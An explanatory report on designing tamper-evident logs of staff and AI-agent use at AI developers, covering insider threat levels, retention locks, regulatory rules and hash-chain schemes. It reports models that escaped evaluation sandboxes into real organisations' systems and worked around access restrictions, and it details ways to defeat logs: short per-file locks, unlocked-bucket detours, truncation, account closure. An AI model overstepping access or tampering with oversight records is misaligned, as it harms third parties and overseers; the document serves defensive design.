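# Tamper-evident audit logs of staff queries and compute use at AI developers

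## What a log of internal AI use records, and whom it must withstand

An audit log is a time-ordered record of who used a system, when, and for what. At an AI developer, it records the queries staff put to the company's own models, the models' answers, and the jobs on the computing clusters that train and run those models. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect if any record is later altered or deleted, even if nothing prevents the change.

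Staff at AI developers use the most capable models before anyone else does. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some insiders may also use "helpful-only" variants, which lack public models' safety filters. Delaney and colleagues identify two main threats from internal use: employees and contractors who misuse, steal or secretly modify such models, and misbehavior by the models themselves. They want developers to tell regulators whether they log all interactions.

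The company normally owns the machines that store such a log and employs the administrators who run them, and those administrators would find it hard to refuse the company's executives. As a result, the log may be easiest to edit for the people with the most to hide.

### Two sample records

The two records below are invented. The fields in the first follow *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which recommends that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools), along with timestamps and identifiers for the user, session and model.

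| Field of a staff query | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213,907 |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:03 UTC |
| Person | Employee 2207, research engineer |
| Agent acting for the person | Coding agent, session 7f3a, which employee 2207 started at 08:50 |
| Model version | Internal build 31, weights fingerprint 9c1e…, safety filters on |
| Prompt | Full text, with the standing instructions and any files or web pages in the model's input |
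| Answer | Full text, with the model's written reasoning and any commands it issued |

The log needs separate fields for the person and the agent because one employee may start dozens of agents and read little of what they do. Without the agent field, a reviewer can't tell a question the employee typed from one an agent generated. Ezell and colleagues, who consider incidents of all kinds, suggest anonymized user identifiers. A log meant to catch insiders can use pseudonyms too, but someone must be able to trace each one to a name.

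A compute job is too big to copy into a log, so its record contains short codes, called fingerprints, computed from the program and from the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| Field of a compute job | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Job number | 90,412 |
| Submitter | Employee 2207, through coding agent session 7f3a |
| Approver | Employee 318, team lead |
| Code fingerprint | 41d7… |
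| Training data | Dataset version 12 |
| Weights fingerprints | 9c1e… at the start, e08b… at the end |
| Accelerators (chips that train and run models) | 512 |
| Hours | 36, or 18,432 accelerator-hours |

The idea of recording the approver and the dataset version comes from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which recommends keeping approvals and waivers alongside the technical facts so that a reviewer can see who authorized a change as well as what changed. A fingerprint can confirm that a given file is the one that ran, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the company must also keep the code itself.

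Fingerprints of the model weights link the two kinds of record. If staff query a model with fingerprint e08b…, an auditor can look up job 90,412 and see who made that model, from what, and with whose approval. If a model answers queries but no recorded job produced it, a job record is missing.

An illustrative developer with 5,000 staff might log 10 million records a day at 20 kB each (around 3,000 words of English, including prompt and answer). That is 2,000 records per employee per day, which only makes sense if agents produce most of them. The log would grow by about 116 records a second, or 3.65 billion a year, and by 200 GB a day, or about 73 TB a year. Compute jobs are too few to change these totals much.

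A year's log would fit on a few large hard drives, but having people read it all would be impractical. A person reading one record a minute for eight hours would cover 480 a day, so the developer would need more than 20,000 such readers, four times its whole staff, to keep up. In practice, software has to do nearly all of the review, and much of it will happen long after the events recorded.

### The argument for logging insiders

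Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for such logs in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Logging is a small part of their proposals, and most of the reasoning would apply equally to theft or fraud.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run monitors that judge a conversation as it happens. Both safeguards look at one session at a time, and some patterns might show only over many sessions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also note that some of the conduct they fear is hard to separate from legal activity such as lobbying, and that searching for a software flaw looks the same whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. They conclude that developers should log usage systematically and review it afterwards, together with information on each user's role and duties. The role matters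 because the same fifty questions about the security of a weapons system may be routine from one employee and alarming from another.

Forethought considers senior executives the largest threat, since they may hold, or simply demand, permission to use models without guardrails or to build hidden loyalties into new ones. It concludes that security must "be robust to even the most senior insiders." This is a much harder standard than corporate security teams usually work to, because they report to those executives. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard at the time could defend against.

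The three authors want outsiders to know who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, at least where the stakes are high, as in military work or AI research. Where publication would be dangerous, they would still share the information with several trusted parties: a significant number of the developer's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors should have deep enough access to verify that what the developer shares is accurate and that its redactions are fair.

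A leader bent on seizing power could switch the logging off. Forethought concedes that this could happen to many of its proposals, but argues that many people are opportunists who would act only if they saw a clear opening, and that a safeguard is awkward to remove if it costs little and has outside supporters. This argument seems stronger for logs than for most safeguards, provided that outsiders receive something from the log on a regular schedule, because they would then notice if it stopped. The argument doesn't address a leader who leaves the log running and quietly edits it, which is why the log should also be tamper-evident.

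Forethought notes that many security measures slow researchers down or create legal risk. A complete log of staff queries is also a powerful surveillance tool. An executive could use it to find out which employee has been asking a model about whistleblower protection.

### What stored transcripts made possible in July 2026

The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* addresses a different risk, that models may scheme against the companies that use them, but recommends much the same minimum: log all internal use of frontier models, analyze the logs afterwards and follow up on anything that looks wrong. Events at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 suggest that a year's worth of old records can be very valuable, even when they are reviewed too late to stop trouble as it happens.

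On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching for similar incidents in its stored transcripts of security exercises, in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but in some cases a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had gained unauthorized access to real systems, which belonged to three organizations. The search found these runs in about a day. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed an intrusion.

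Before this, nobody at Anthropic had reread most of these transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. The discovery was possible because the company had stored the transcripts, so someone who thought of a question in July could check it against records from April.

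In a September follow-up, Anthropic says its first search missed a set of transcripts, which were discovered in August while staff were assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the flagged ones. It found no further case as severe. At 10 million records a day, the illustrative developer above would take 48 days to log 481 million records. That rate is probably not excessive, because a single transcript can hold many queries (the runs behind the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each).

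Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, unless it had detected a violation or the law required longer storage. Under a 30-day rule, the evidence from January and April would have been deleted before anyone looked for it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the developer can extend, with longer storage for riskier uses.

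The other is content. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the stored transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and observed what they did. Based on this and other analyses, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation and found biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers could not have done this work with a log of only names, times and model versions, which would have shown just that the runs took place. Similar reviews have since found less serious cases outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around access restrictions, in some instances on US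 government websites.

The episode is weaker evidence for tamper-evident logs in particular. Anthropic found the incidents, reported them and kept the transcripts, and there is no sign that anyone tried to remove one. But outsiders have only the company's word that no transcripts were missing from the set it searched. METR's wide access to the files doesn't settle this, because the files would not include a deleted transcript. A second, independent record would help. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether anyone had collected network logs of the evaluation environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

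### An insider who could change the logs

Nickolas Sharp had a reason to remove records. He was a senior developer at a maker of wireless communications products. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021) that he also administered the company's Amazon cloud service. SecurityWeek noted that the Justice Department's documents don't name the company, but The Record identified it as Ubiquiti in *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* (2021).

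In December 2020 Sharp used these administrative rights to download gigabytes of confidential data. Prosecutors said at sentencing that Sharp also altered log retention policies and renamed session files so that coworkers would appear responsible (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, 2023). Retention policies set how long a system keeps its logs before deleting them automatically. Shortening that period destroys evidence without a delete command, and it looks like routine maintenance.

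Ubiquiti then put Sharp on the team responding to the breach. While on that team, Sharp wrote to the company as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused and called in law enforcement.

The evidence that exposed Sharp came largely from outside the company's systems. Sharp used a virtual private network (VPN) to mask the network address of the home connection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's account when Sharp pleaded guilty, a brief internet outage at home revealed the real address during the theft. The Record reported that investigators also traced the VPN to an account Sharp had bought through PayPal, whose records were beyond the reach of Sharp's administrator rights. The outage was luck, and a careful insider might have paid another way.

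The case also shows that a rule against deletion is not enough, because the renamed session files were still there but pointed to the wrong people.

### Five levels of insider

Whether a log withstands an insider depends on what that insider controls. The levels below rank people by their power over the log, and each level includes all the powers of those before it.

| Level | Who | Power over the log |
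|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary user | Creates records by using models and computers, with no rights over stored ones |
| 2 | Log administrator | Can edit, rename or delete stored records and change how long the system keeps them |
| 3 | Holder of the log's signing keys | Can make false records, or a false summary of the whole log, that pass as genuine |
| 4 | Company leadership acting together | Can command every administrator, key and machine in the company and replace the logging software |
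| 5 | Leadership with one or more outside holders on its side | Can falsify or suppress some of the copies, signatures or keys that outsiders hold |

Sharp was at level 2. An employee who asks a model for something forbidden and hopes that nobody reads the log is at level 1, and any log that this employee can't write to is sufficient. Level 3 matters because many designs rely on a digital signature, which gives little protection against the person who holds the key. At level 4, dividing duties within the company no longer protects the log, because the leadership can order the administrator and the key holder to cooperate, or dismiss them. The leadership can't change what another organization already holds, so the designs that survive level 4 all place something outside the company. At level 5, the leadership has bribed, pressured or persuaded one of those outsiders. The design determines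 how many of them it must win over.

An AI agent's insider level depends on the permissions it runs with. A coding agent that can change log settings is a level 2 insider, regardless of its user's job title.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a log holds five records, and the third is a query its author regrets. If the log is tamper-evident, an administrator may be able to delete that record, but a later check will show that something is missing. The check won't restore the record, and it works only if somebody performs it using information the administrator couldn't change.

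If a log is tamper-proof, attempts to delete its records fail. Calling a log tamper-proof is a much stronger claim than calling it tamper-evident, and people rarely have grounds for it, since a log is stored on physical equipment that somebody can unplug, reformat or burn. The literature doesn't always separate the two. Ojewale and colleagues list "immutability" among the features of an audit trail and define it as being tamper-evident or read-only, which are different guarantees.

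A log is complete only if every use produces a record. If the person behind record 3 had instead run the model on a machine that sent nothing to the log, the log would hold four correctly numbered records and pass every check for tampering. Such gaps can arise without a conspiracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that stopped a safety filter from blocking content and also stopped the logging of what the filter flagged, although raw transcripts survived. Detecting use that bypasses the log requires separate methods.

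A log is confidential if only the intended people can read it. An insider log will contain unreleased research, security weaknesses, answers too dangerous to publish, and anything staff have told a model about their health or their manager. Forethought wants to share the log with several parties, which conflicts with confidentiality, and a developer's lawyers will probably point this out. But an outsider can hold evidence about a log, or even a full encrypted copy, without being able to read it, so the conflict is smaller than it looks.

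### Hashes, codes, signatures and encryption

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 32-byte hashes. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the hash completely. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, but finding a pair would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, more than any computer could make. A day of the illustrative developer's log takes up 200 GB, and the hashes of all its records take up 320 MB. A hash protects a record only if it is stored where an attacker can't change it, because anyone who can replace both the record and its hash can compute a new hash to match the altered record.

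A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key. The logging server computes a short tag from the record and the key, and someone who changes the record without the key can't produce the matching tag. But checking a tag requires the same key as making one, so an auditor who can verify the log could also forge it. For the same reason, a company that shows valid tags to a court proves only that someone with the key made them.

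A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. An outside auditor can therefore verify records without being able to forge them. An ordinary processor can make thousands of signatures a second, so it can easily sign 116 records a second. Signatures fail against level 3, for the reason already given. They also don't reveal deletions. If an administrator at level 2 deletes record 3 and its signature, the other four records still verify.

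In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. (For long records, software encrypts the text with a new one-time key and then encrypts that key with the public key.) The logging server can therefore write records that neither it nor the company's administrators can read back from the log, as long as someone else holds the private key. But encryption alone doesn't show who wrote a record, because an administrator could use the same public key to encrypt an invented query.

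## Append-only storage: write-once media and retention locks

Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. It is meant to prevent tampering, whereas hashes and signatures only help a checker notice it. The protection it gives depends on what enforces the rule against deletion.

### Convention, permission and the store itself

In the weakest arrangement, a log is append-only because the programmers wrote no code that deletes from it. The audit log in *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) is an example. Memorywire is a proposed common format for the memories that AI agents keep between sessions, and its reference software records operations and human approvals in the log. The software only adds rows, but the log is stored in a SQLite database, which is an ordinary file. Anyone who can write to that file can delete rows or invent an approval to frame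 a colleague. Munirathinam acknowledges that the log is append-only "by code convention" and plans to link its rows with hashes and export them regularly to locked storage.

Other designs use stronger words for a similar guarantee. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway through which AI agents reach business software, and defines an audit event as an "immutable record". It also states that the protocol does not guarantee safety against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway and its administrative controls, so the claim of immutability doesn't extend to the level 2 insider.

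For stronger protection, the company can give the logging server a database account that can only insert rows, so an intruder who takes over the server can't erase past entries. But whoever manages the permissions can grant themselves the right to delete entries, use it, and then revoke it.

The strongest arrangement builds the append-only rule into the storage system. A recordable optical disc does this physically, because the laser permanently changes the disc's surface. The illustrative developer's 200 GB a day would fill two 100 GB discs, or 730 a year. An insider could still burn an edited copy and destroy the original, so someone has to number and track the discs. Most companies now use a retention lock instead, which is software that rejects any request to change or delete a file before a set date.

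### How a retention lock works

Object Lock is a feature of S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. A file can have several versions, and each lock protects one version.

Suppose the illustrative developer uploads one file a minute, with about 7,000 records in each. The sample query that employee 2207's agent sent at 09:14:03 on 12 November 2026 goes into the 09:14 file. Under the rules in AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the following would happen:

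1. Before any logging starts, the developer turns on Object Lock for the bucket and sets a default of 365 days in "compliance mode", the stricter of two settings.
2. At 09:15 the logging server uploads the file. S3 adds 365 days to the time of creation and stores the result, 12 November 2027, as the file's retain-until date.
3. An administrator tries to delete the file permanently, which requires naming the version. S3 returns an error.
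4. The administrator tries again without naming a version. S3 reports success, but it has only placed a "delete marker" on top of the file. The file disappears from ordinary listings, while the locked version is still there.
5. The administrator uploads an edited file under the same name. S3 accepts it as a new version, and anyone who opens the file by name now gets the edited one. The original is still there too.
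6. After the retain-until date, anyone with ordinary deletion rights can delete the original.

Steps 4 and 5 are easy to overlook. An insider could use them to mislead a careless reader of a locked bucket without breaking any lock, much as Sharp did with renamed session files. An auditor therefore has to list every version of each file and start with the oldest.

The other setting, "governance mode", stops most users from deleting a locked file, but anyone with a particular bypass permission can delete it if their request includes an instruction to override the lock. AWS's web console includes that instruction by default, so a privileged administrator may be able to delete a file under governance mode as easily as any other.

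Compliance mode has no bypass permission. Even the root user, the login with full power over an AWS account, can't delete or overwrite a locked version, switch it to governance mode or shorten its retention period. The root user can still carry out steps 4 and 5 and change the default retention settings for files that arrive later.

### Choosing the period, and what happens when it ends

A retention lock stops protecting logs when it expires, so its length should depend on how late an investigation might start. A six-month lock would have expired by the time Anthropic found its January 2026 incident.

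Long locks take a lot of storage, about 511 TB for seven years of the illustrative log, and they prevent the company from removing a record that should never have been there, such as an employee's medical question or a pasted password. The second drawback may be the best argument against compliance mode for a log of everything staff type. A developer can reduce the problem by starting with a moderate lock period and extending it for records that turn out to matter, though nobody can reverse an extension under compliance mode.

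S3 also offers a "legal hold", which has no end date, but any user with the relevant permission can remove it. An investigator who suspects the administrators should therefore extend the retention period as well. When the right end date isn't known in advance, AWS offers a variable retention period that starts only when someone releases a hold. A developer could use this to keep all records of a model until two years after its retirement.

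The only way to delete a file early under compliance mode is to close the whole AWS account. AWS keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days, during which the customer can reopen it, and then deletes them. Only the root user can close a standalone account. Large companies often group many accounts under a management account, and according to AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory*, someone using the management account can close the others without logging in to each one as root. A developer that wants its log to survive a rogue administrator must keep that person from using either the root login or the management account.

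Closing an account is easy to notice. AWS emails the root user's address, and the company's list of accounts shows the account as closed for up to 90 days. An outside auditor who reads the bucket every week would discover the closure with most of the 90 days left to seek a court order. If the company encrypts the files with a key it controls, it could instead destroy the key, which is harder to notice because every file becomes unreadable while all the locks stay in place.

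### The US rule for broker-dealers

Securities firms have used write-once storage for decades because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required it. SEC Rule 17a-4 covers the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Until 2023, a firm that kept those records electronically had to use a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".

The SEC has gradually broadened what it accepts as write-once storage. In 2003 it confirmed that firms didn't need optical disks and could use a system whose combined hardware and software prevented changes. In 2019 it accepted software alone. A retention lock on ordinary rewritable disks can therefore legally count as write-once storage.

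The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) added an alternative to write-once storage. A firm may now keep its records in an editable system if the system maintains a complete audit trail that shows every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must also allow the firm to recreate the original record.

Firms had complained that they were paying for a second system just to satisfy the rule. The SEC acknowledged that its staff usually asked for records from the firms' everyday systems, which are easier to search, and asked for the write-once copy only when they suspected that records had been altered.

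The SEC designed the audit-trail option to give the same protection as write-once storage, reasoning that both require a specific outcome examiners can test, which is that the firm can produce the original record. That seems reasonable for honest mistakes and for ordinary users. It is less convincing for administrators, because someone has to administer the audit trail too. An AI developer that took this option would need to protect its log of changes from the same people who administer the original log. SEC staff wanted the write-once copy only when they suspected alteration, and a log of insiders' activity has to be ready for that situation.

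The 2022 amendments also weakened a safeguard against senior management. Firms previously had to engage an outside party that could download the records itself and promised to help regulators obtain them. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that an executive officer of the firm can now make that promise instead. This is probably tolerable for a broker-dealer, which examiners inspect anyway, but a log meant to be secure against an AI developer's own leadership would need the outside party.

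The SEC may change its recordkeeping rule again. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* reports that the rule is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, wants the SEC to stop requiring cloud providers to file undertakings about the records they store, and says some providers refuse to file them.

### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies follow. Control AU-9 covers the protection of audit information. Its basic version tells an organization to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. The optional enhancements include:

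- **Write-once media.** The organization writes audit trails to media that the hardware makes unchangeable. NIST counts recordable discs but not tapes or USB drives with a write-protect switch, since somebody can flip the switch back.
- **Separate systems.** The organization regularly copies records to a physically different system from the one it is auditing, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically control the other.
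- **Cryptographic protection.** The organization uses methods such as signed hashes to protect the integrity of the records.
- **Dual authorization.** Two people must approve before anyone moves or deletes the audit information the organization has chosen to cover.

NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes storing audit logs on a separate system and protecting them cryptographically. None of its standard baselines includes write-once media or dual authorization, so an organization can meet the highest baseline while a single administrator can still delete the log.

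Dual authorization helps against a lone level 2 insider like Sharp, who would have needed to recruit or deceive a colleague. But like any division of duties inside the company, it fails at level 4. The word "unauthorized" in the basic control has a similar weakness, because the company's leadership decides what is authorized.

### Ways around a lock

A genuine retention lock can still be too short. In S3, a retention period sent with an individual file overrides the bucket's default. An administrator who controls the logging server could upload every file in compliance mode with a one-day retention period, then delete the inconvenient ones once it expires. A reviewer who checked only that the bucket's default was 365 days, or that each file was in compliance mode, would find nothing wrong. AWS lets customers set a minimum period in the bucket's policy, which would block such uploads, but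 someone with permission to edit the policy could remove the minimum. Auditors should therefore check the retain-until dates on the files themselves, and do so often, because they cannot check the date on a deleted file.

Another attack alters records before they reach locked storage. Suppose an administrator switches the logging server to an unlocked bucket at 14:00 and switches it back at 14:20. The administrator can edit the roughly 139,000 records written in between. The administrator deletes three, renumbers the rest and uploads them to the locked bucket, where the retention lock protects the edited version.

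S3 assigns each file a creation time, so an auditor could notice files that arrived up to 20 minutes late. A program that dropped one person's records as they passed through would cause no delay for an auditor to notice. If the administrator made the change through an AWS service, it may have been captured by CloudTrail, which records actions taken in an AWS account. That record is more useful in a bucket belonging to a different account. AWS notes that when an account closes, its buckets disappear and trails stop delivering to them.

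Developers that own their storage hardware can use MinIO, a storage program with a compliance mode much like Amazon's. This mode disables every programming command that could alter a record or delete it early. Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, assessed MinIO running on the customer's own premises and concluded that it met the pre-2022 version of the SEC rule if the customer configured it properly.

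One of Cohasset's conditions is that every machine take its time from an external server, because a one-year lock would expire at once if a storage server's clock jumped forward a year. MinIO also blocks local changes to the clock. These measures should stop an administrator who can only send commands to MinIO from ending a lock early. They wouldn't stop a company that controls the building and the network, which could feed the machines a false time, replace the MinIO software, or take out the drives and wipe them. Cohasset also recommends applying retention controls within 24 hours of storing a record, but a customer who took the full 24 hours would leave the newest day of records unprotected.

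A developer that sells cloud storage, such as Google, has the same difficulty even if it turns on every lock in its own commercial product.

The vendor may also withdraw the product. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), launched in 2019, recorded every change to a database in a permanent journal that customers couldn't edit. In July 2024 AWS announced that support would end on 31 July 2025 and suggested that customers move to Aurora PostgreSQL, a conventional database in which a sufficiently privileged administrator can delete rows. Each customer had to export its own history and load it somewhere else, which gave its administrators an opportunity to change it during the move. Someone who had saved one of QLDB's cryptographic summaries beforehand could check the exported journal against it. S3 is far more widely used than QLDB was and is unlikely to disappear, but a developer planning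 to keep records for ten years should decide in advance who will supervise a move.

### Which insiders a lock stops

The table gives the lowest insider level that can destroy or alter records already in the store.

| Arrangement | Lowest level that defeats it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only by code convention | 2 | Edit the log file directly |
| Permissions, including governance mode | 2 | Use or grant the right to delete |
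| Compliance mode on the company's own hardware | 2 if the administrator can reach the machines, otherwise 4 | Replace the software or wipe the drives |
| Compliance mode at a cloud provider, in the company's account | 4, if log administrators can't close the account | Close the account and wait 90 days |
| Compliance mode at a cloud provider, in an outsider's account | 5 | Win over the outsider or the provider |

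Level 3 insiders also hold the signing keys, but this doesn't change the table's results because the lock doesn't depend on signatures. The table covers only records that have already reached storage. A level 2 insider who controls the logging server can falsify records before they arrive under any of the five arrangements.

In the last two rows, the developer's administrators can no longer secretly alter old records, and everyone relies on the cloud provider to enforce the lock. This works well for most customers, because AWS would risk losing a great deal of business if it deleted locked files as a favor, and its staff have no interest in what employee 2207 asked a model. However, a cloud provider may have a stake in an AI developer. Amazon, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

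An outsider also needs direct access to the storage to benefit from the lock. If the company instead gives an auditor a drive that it says holds the log, the auditor can't tell whether the files were ever locked, because files copied from a locked bucket look the same as files copied from an unlocked one.

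## Hash chains and keys destroyed after use

A retention lock leaves no mark on a copied file, whereas a hash chain puts evidence into the log itself. The logging server stores a hash beside each record and computes it from that record and the hash before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, record<sub>i</sub>)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h<sub>0</sub> is a fixed, public starting value. h<sub>i−1</sub> depends on the previous record and the hash before that, so the latest hash depends on every record in the log and on their order.

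The idea of linking records with hashes comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), which sought a way to prove when a document existed without trusting the service that issued the timestamp. Their service gives each customer a signed certificate that includes details of the previous customer's request and a hash linking it to earlier ones. To backdate a document, a dishonest service would have to insert it among certificates that other customers already hold. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask the next customer for their certificate and continue down the chain. Haber and Stornetta saw one remaining fraud, a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used the method since 1995 and has printed its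 current hash in the New York Times.

This design depends heavily on customers who hold certificates. A company that chains its own internal log uses the same formula but has no such customers.

### Five records and one edit

A toy hash is enough to show how the links work: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the record, and keep the last three digits. The records are plain numbers and the starting value is 500. (Unlike SHA-256, this toy function makes it easy to find two inputs with the same hash.)

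| Record | Content | Calculation | Stored hash | Hash if record 3 becomes 419 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 7 × 500 + 120 = 3,620 | 620 | 620 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 620 + 45 = 4,385 | 385 | 385 |
| 3 | 412 | 7 × 385 + 412 = 3,107 | 107 | 114 |
| 4 | 88 | 7 × 107 + 88 = 837 | 837 | 886 |
| 5 | 254 | 7 × 837 + 254 = 6,113 | 113 | 456 |

Suppose a log administrator changes record 3 from 412 to 419 and nothing else. A checker who recomputes the chain gets a hash of 114 for record 3, but the log holds 107. If the administrator overwrites 107 with 114, the mismatch moves to record 4, where the checker gets 886 instead of 837. Deleting record 3 also causes a mismatch, because record 4 would then follow record 2, whose hash is 385, and the checker would get 783 for record 4 instead of 837.

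But the administrator can also replace the last three hashes with 114, 886 and 456, and then every check passes. The formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this. Replacing the toy function with SHA-256 wouldn't prevent this either, because the administrator doesn't need to find two inputs with the same hash. Only someone who had saved the old final hash, 113, where the administrator couldn't change it could detect the edit.

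Truncation, or removing the most recent records, is even easier. If the administrator deletes records 4 and 5, the remaining hashes are 620, 385 and 107, just as they were when the log had three records. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) admit this about the log in *BioFirewall*, a program that screens AI-written plans for editing genomes: "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". In their release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could truncate the log or rewrite it from any point. The verifier can check the log against a latest hash and a record count stored elsewhere, but the release doesn't include a service to store them.

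Truncation is a clumsy way to hide one old record. If an administrator truncated the log at 09:15 to remove employee 2207's query of 09:14:03, they would also delete about 6,600 later records and leave a gap of nearly a minute in the timestamps. Recomputing the chain without the query would remove only that record.

Ali and colleagues also let an operator compute the chain with a secret key, so that someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recompute it. They can still truncate the log, because the older values remain valid. The logging server needs the key for every new record, so an intruder who takes over the server can use the key to rewrite the entire log.

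### Schneier and Kelsey's scheme

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed changing the key after every record and destroying the old one. They described the method in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) and in a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It involves a logging server, which an attacker may eventually take over, and a second machine that everyone trusts. Leaving out some fixed labels, it works as follows:

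1. The server and the trusted machine agree on a random secret, A<sub>0</sub>. The server writes an opening record and waits for a signed reply from the trusted machine, which it also logs. Nobody can later delete the whole log and pretend that it never existed.
2. For record j, the server hashes the current secret A<sub>j</sub> together with the record's type to get an encryption key, K<sub>j</sub> = H(type<sub>j</sub>, A<sub>j</sub>), and encrypts the record with it.
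3. The server extends a hash chain over the encrypted records: Y<sub>j</sub> = H(Y<sub>j−1</sub>, encrypted record<sub>j</sub>, type<sub>j</sub>).
4. It computes Z<sub>j</sub>, a message authentication code for Y<sub>j</sub> with A<sub>j</sub> as the key.
5. It stores the type, the encrypted record, Y<sub>j</sub> and Z<sub>j</sub>.
6. It computes the next secret, A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>), and permanently erases A<sub>j</sub> and K<sub>j</sub>.
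7. To close the log, it writes a final record and erases the last secret.

The trusted machine still has A<sub>0</sub>, so it can compute every later secret, check every code and read every record. It can also give an investigator the encryption keys for selected records. Nobody can compute A<sub>j</sub> from K<sub>j</sub>, so the investigator can read those records but not forge them. The key calculation includes the record type, so if an investigator who may read only coding queries asks for a medical query's key by calling it a coding query, the trusted machine computes a key that doesn't open the record.

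### Before and after a break-in

Suppose an intruder takes over the server just after it writes record 3 and erases A<sub>3</sub>. The intruder finds A<sub>4</sub> in memory and can compute A<sub>5</sub>, A<sub>6</sub> and so on, but recovering A<sub>3</sub> would mean running the hash function backwards. Without the old secrets, the intruder can't read records 0 to 3 or make valid codes for altered versions of them.

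This property, called forward integrity, means that nobody can use what they find in a break-in to alter earlier records undetected. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) credits Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining it for audit logs, in a 1997 technical report. In Bellare and Yee's design, the key changes once per time period, and the server ends each period with a record of how many entries it contained. With one-minute periods, the illustrative developer would change keys 1,440 times a day instead of 10 million times. But an intruder would get the key for the current minute, which could cover up to 7,000 records.

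No such scheme protects records written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the server logs. Schneier and Kelsey call this the primary limitation of their work. A careful intruder could leave the old records alone and continue the log as if nothing had happened, or fake signs of an attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when the break-in began.

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in the protection of earlier records as well. The first is truncation. The intruder who holds A<sub>4</sub> can delete records 2 and 3, and records 0 and 1 will still pass every check. The intruder can't add a new record 2, or a valid closing record in its place, without A<sub>2</sub>, so the shortened log has to end at record 1. If the trusted machine doesn't know how many records to expect, it can't distinguish this log from one left by a server that crashed or had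 nothing to log. A sudden stop would be conspicuous in a log that normally grows by 116 records a second, but it might go unnoticed in a log of large training jobs, which could go days without a new record.

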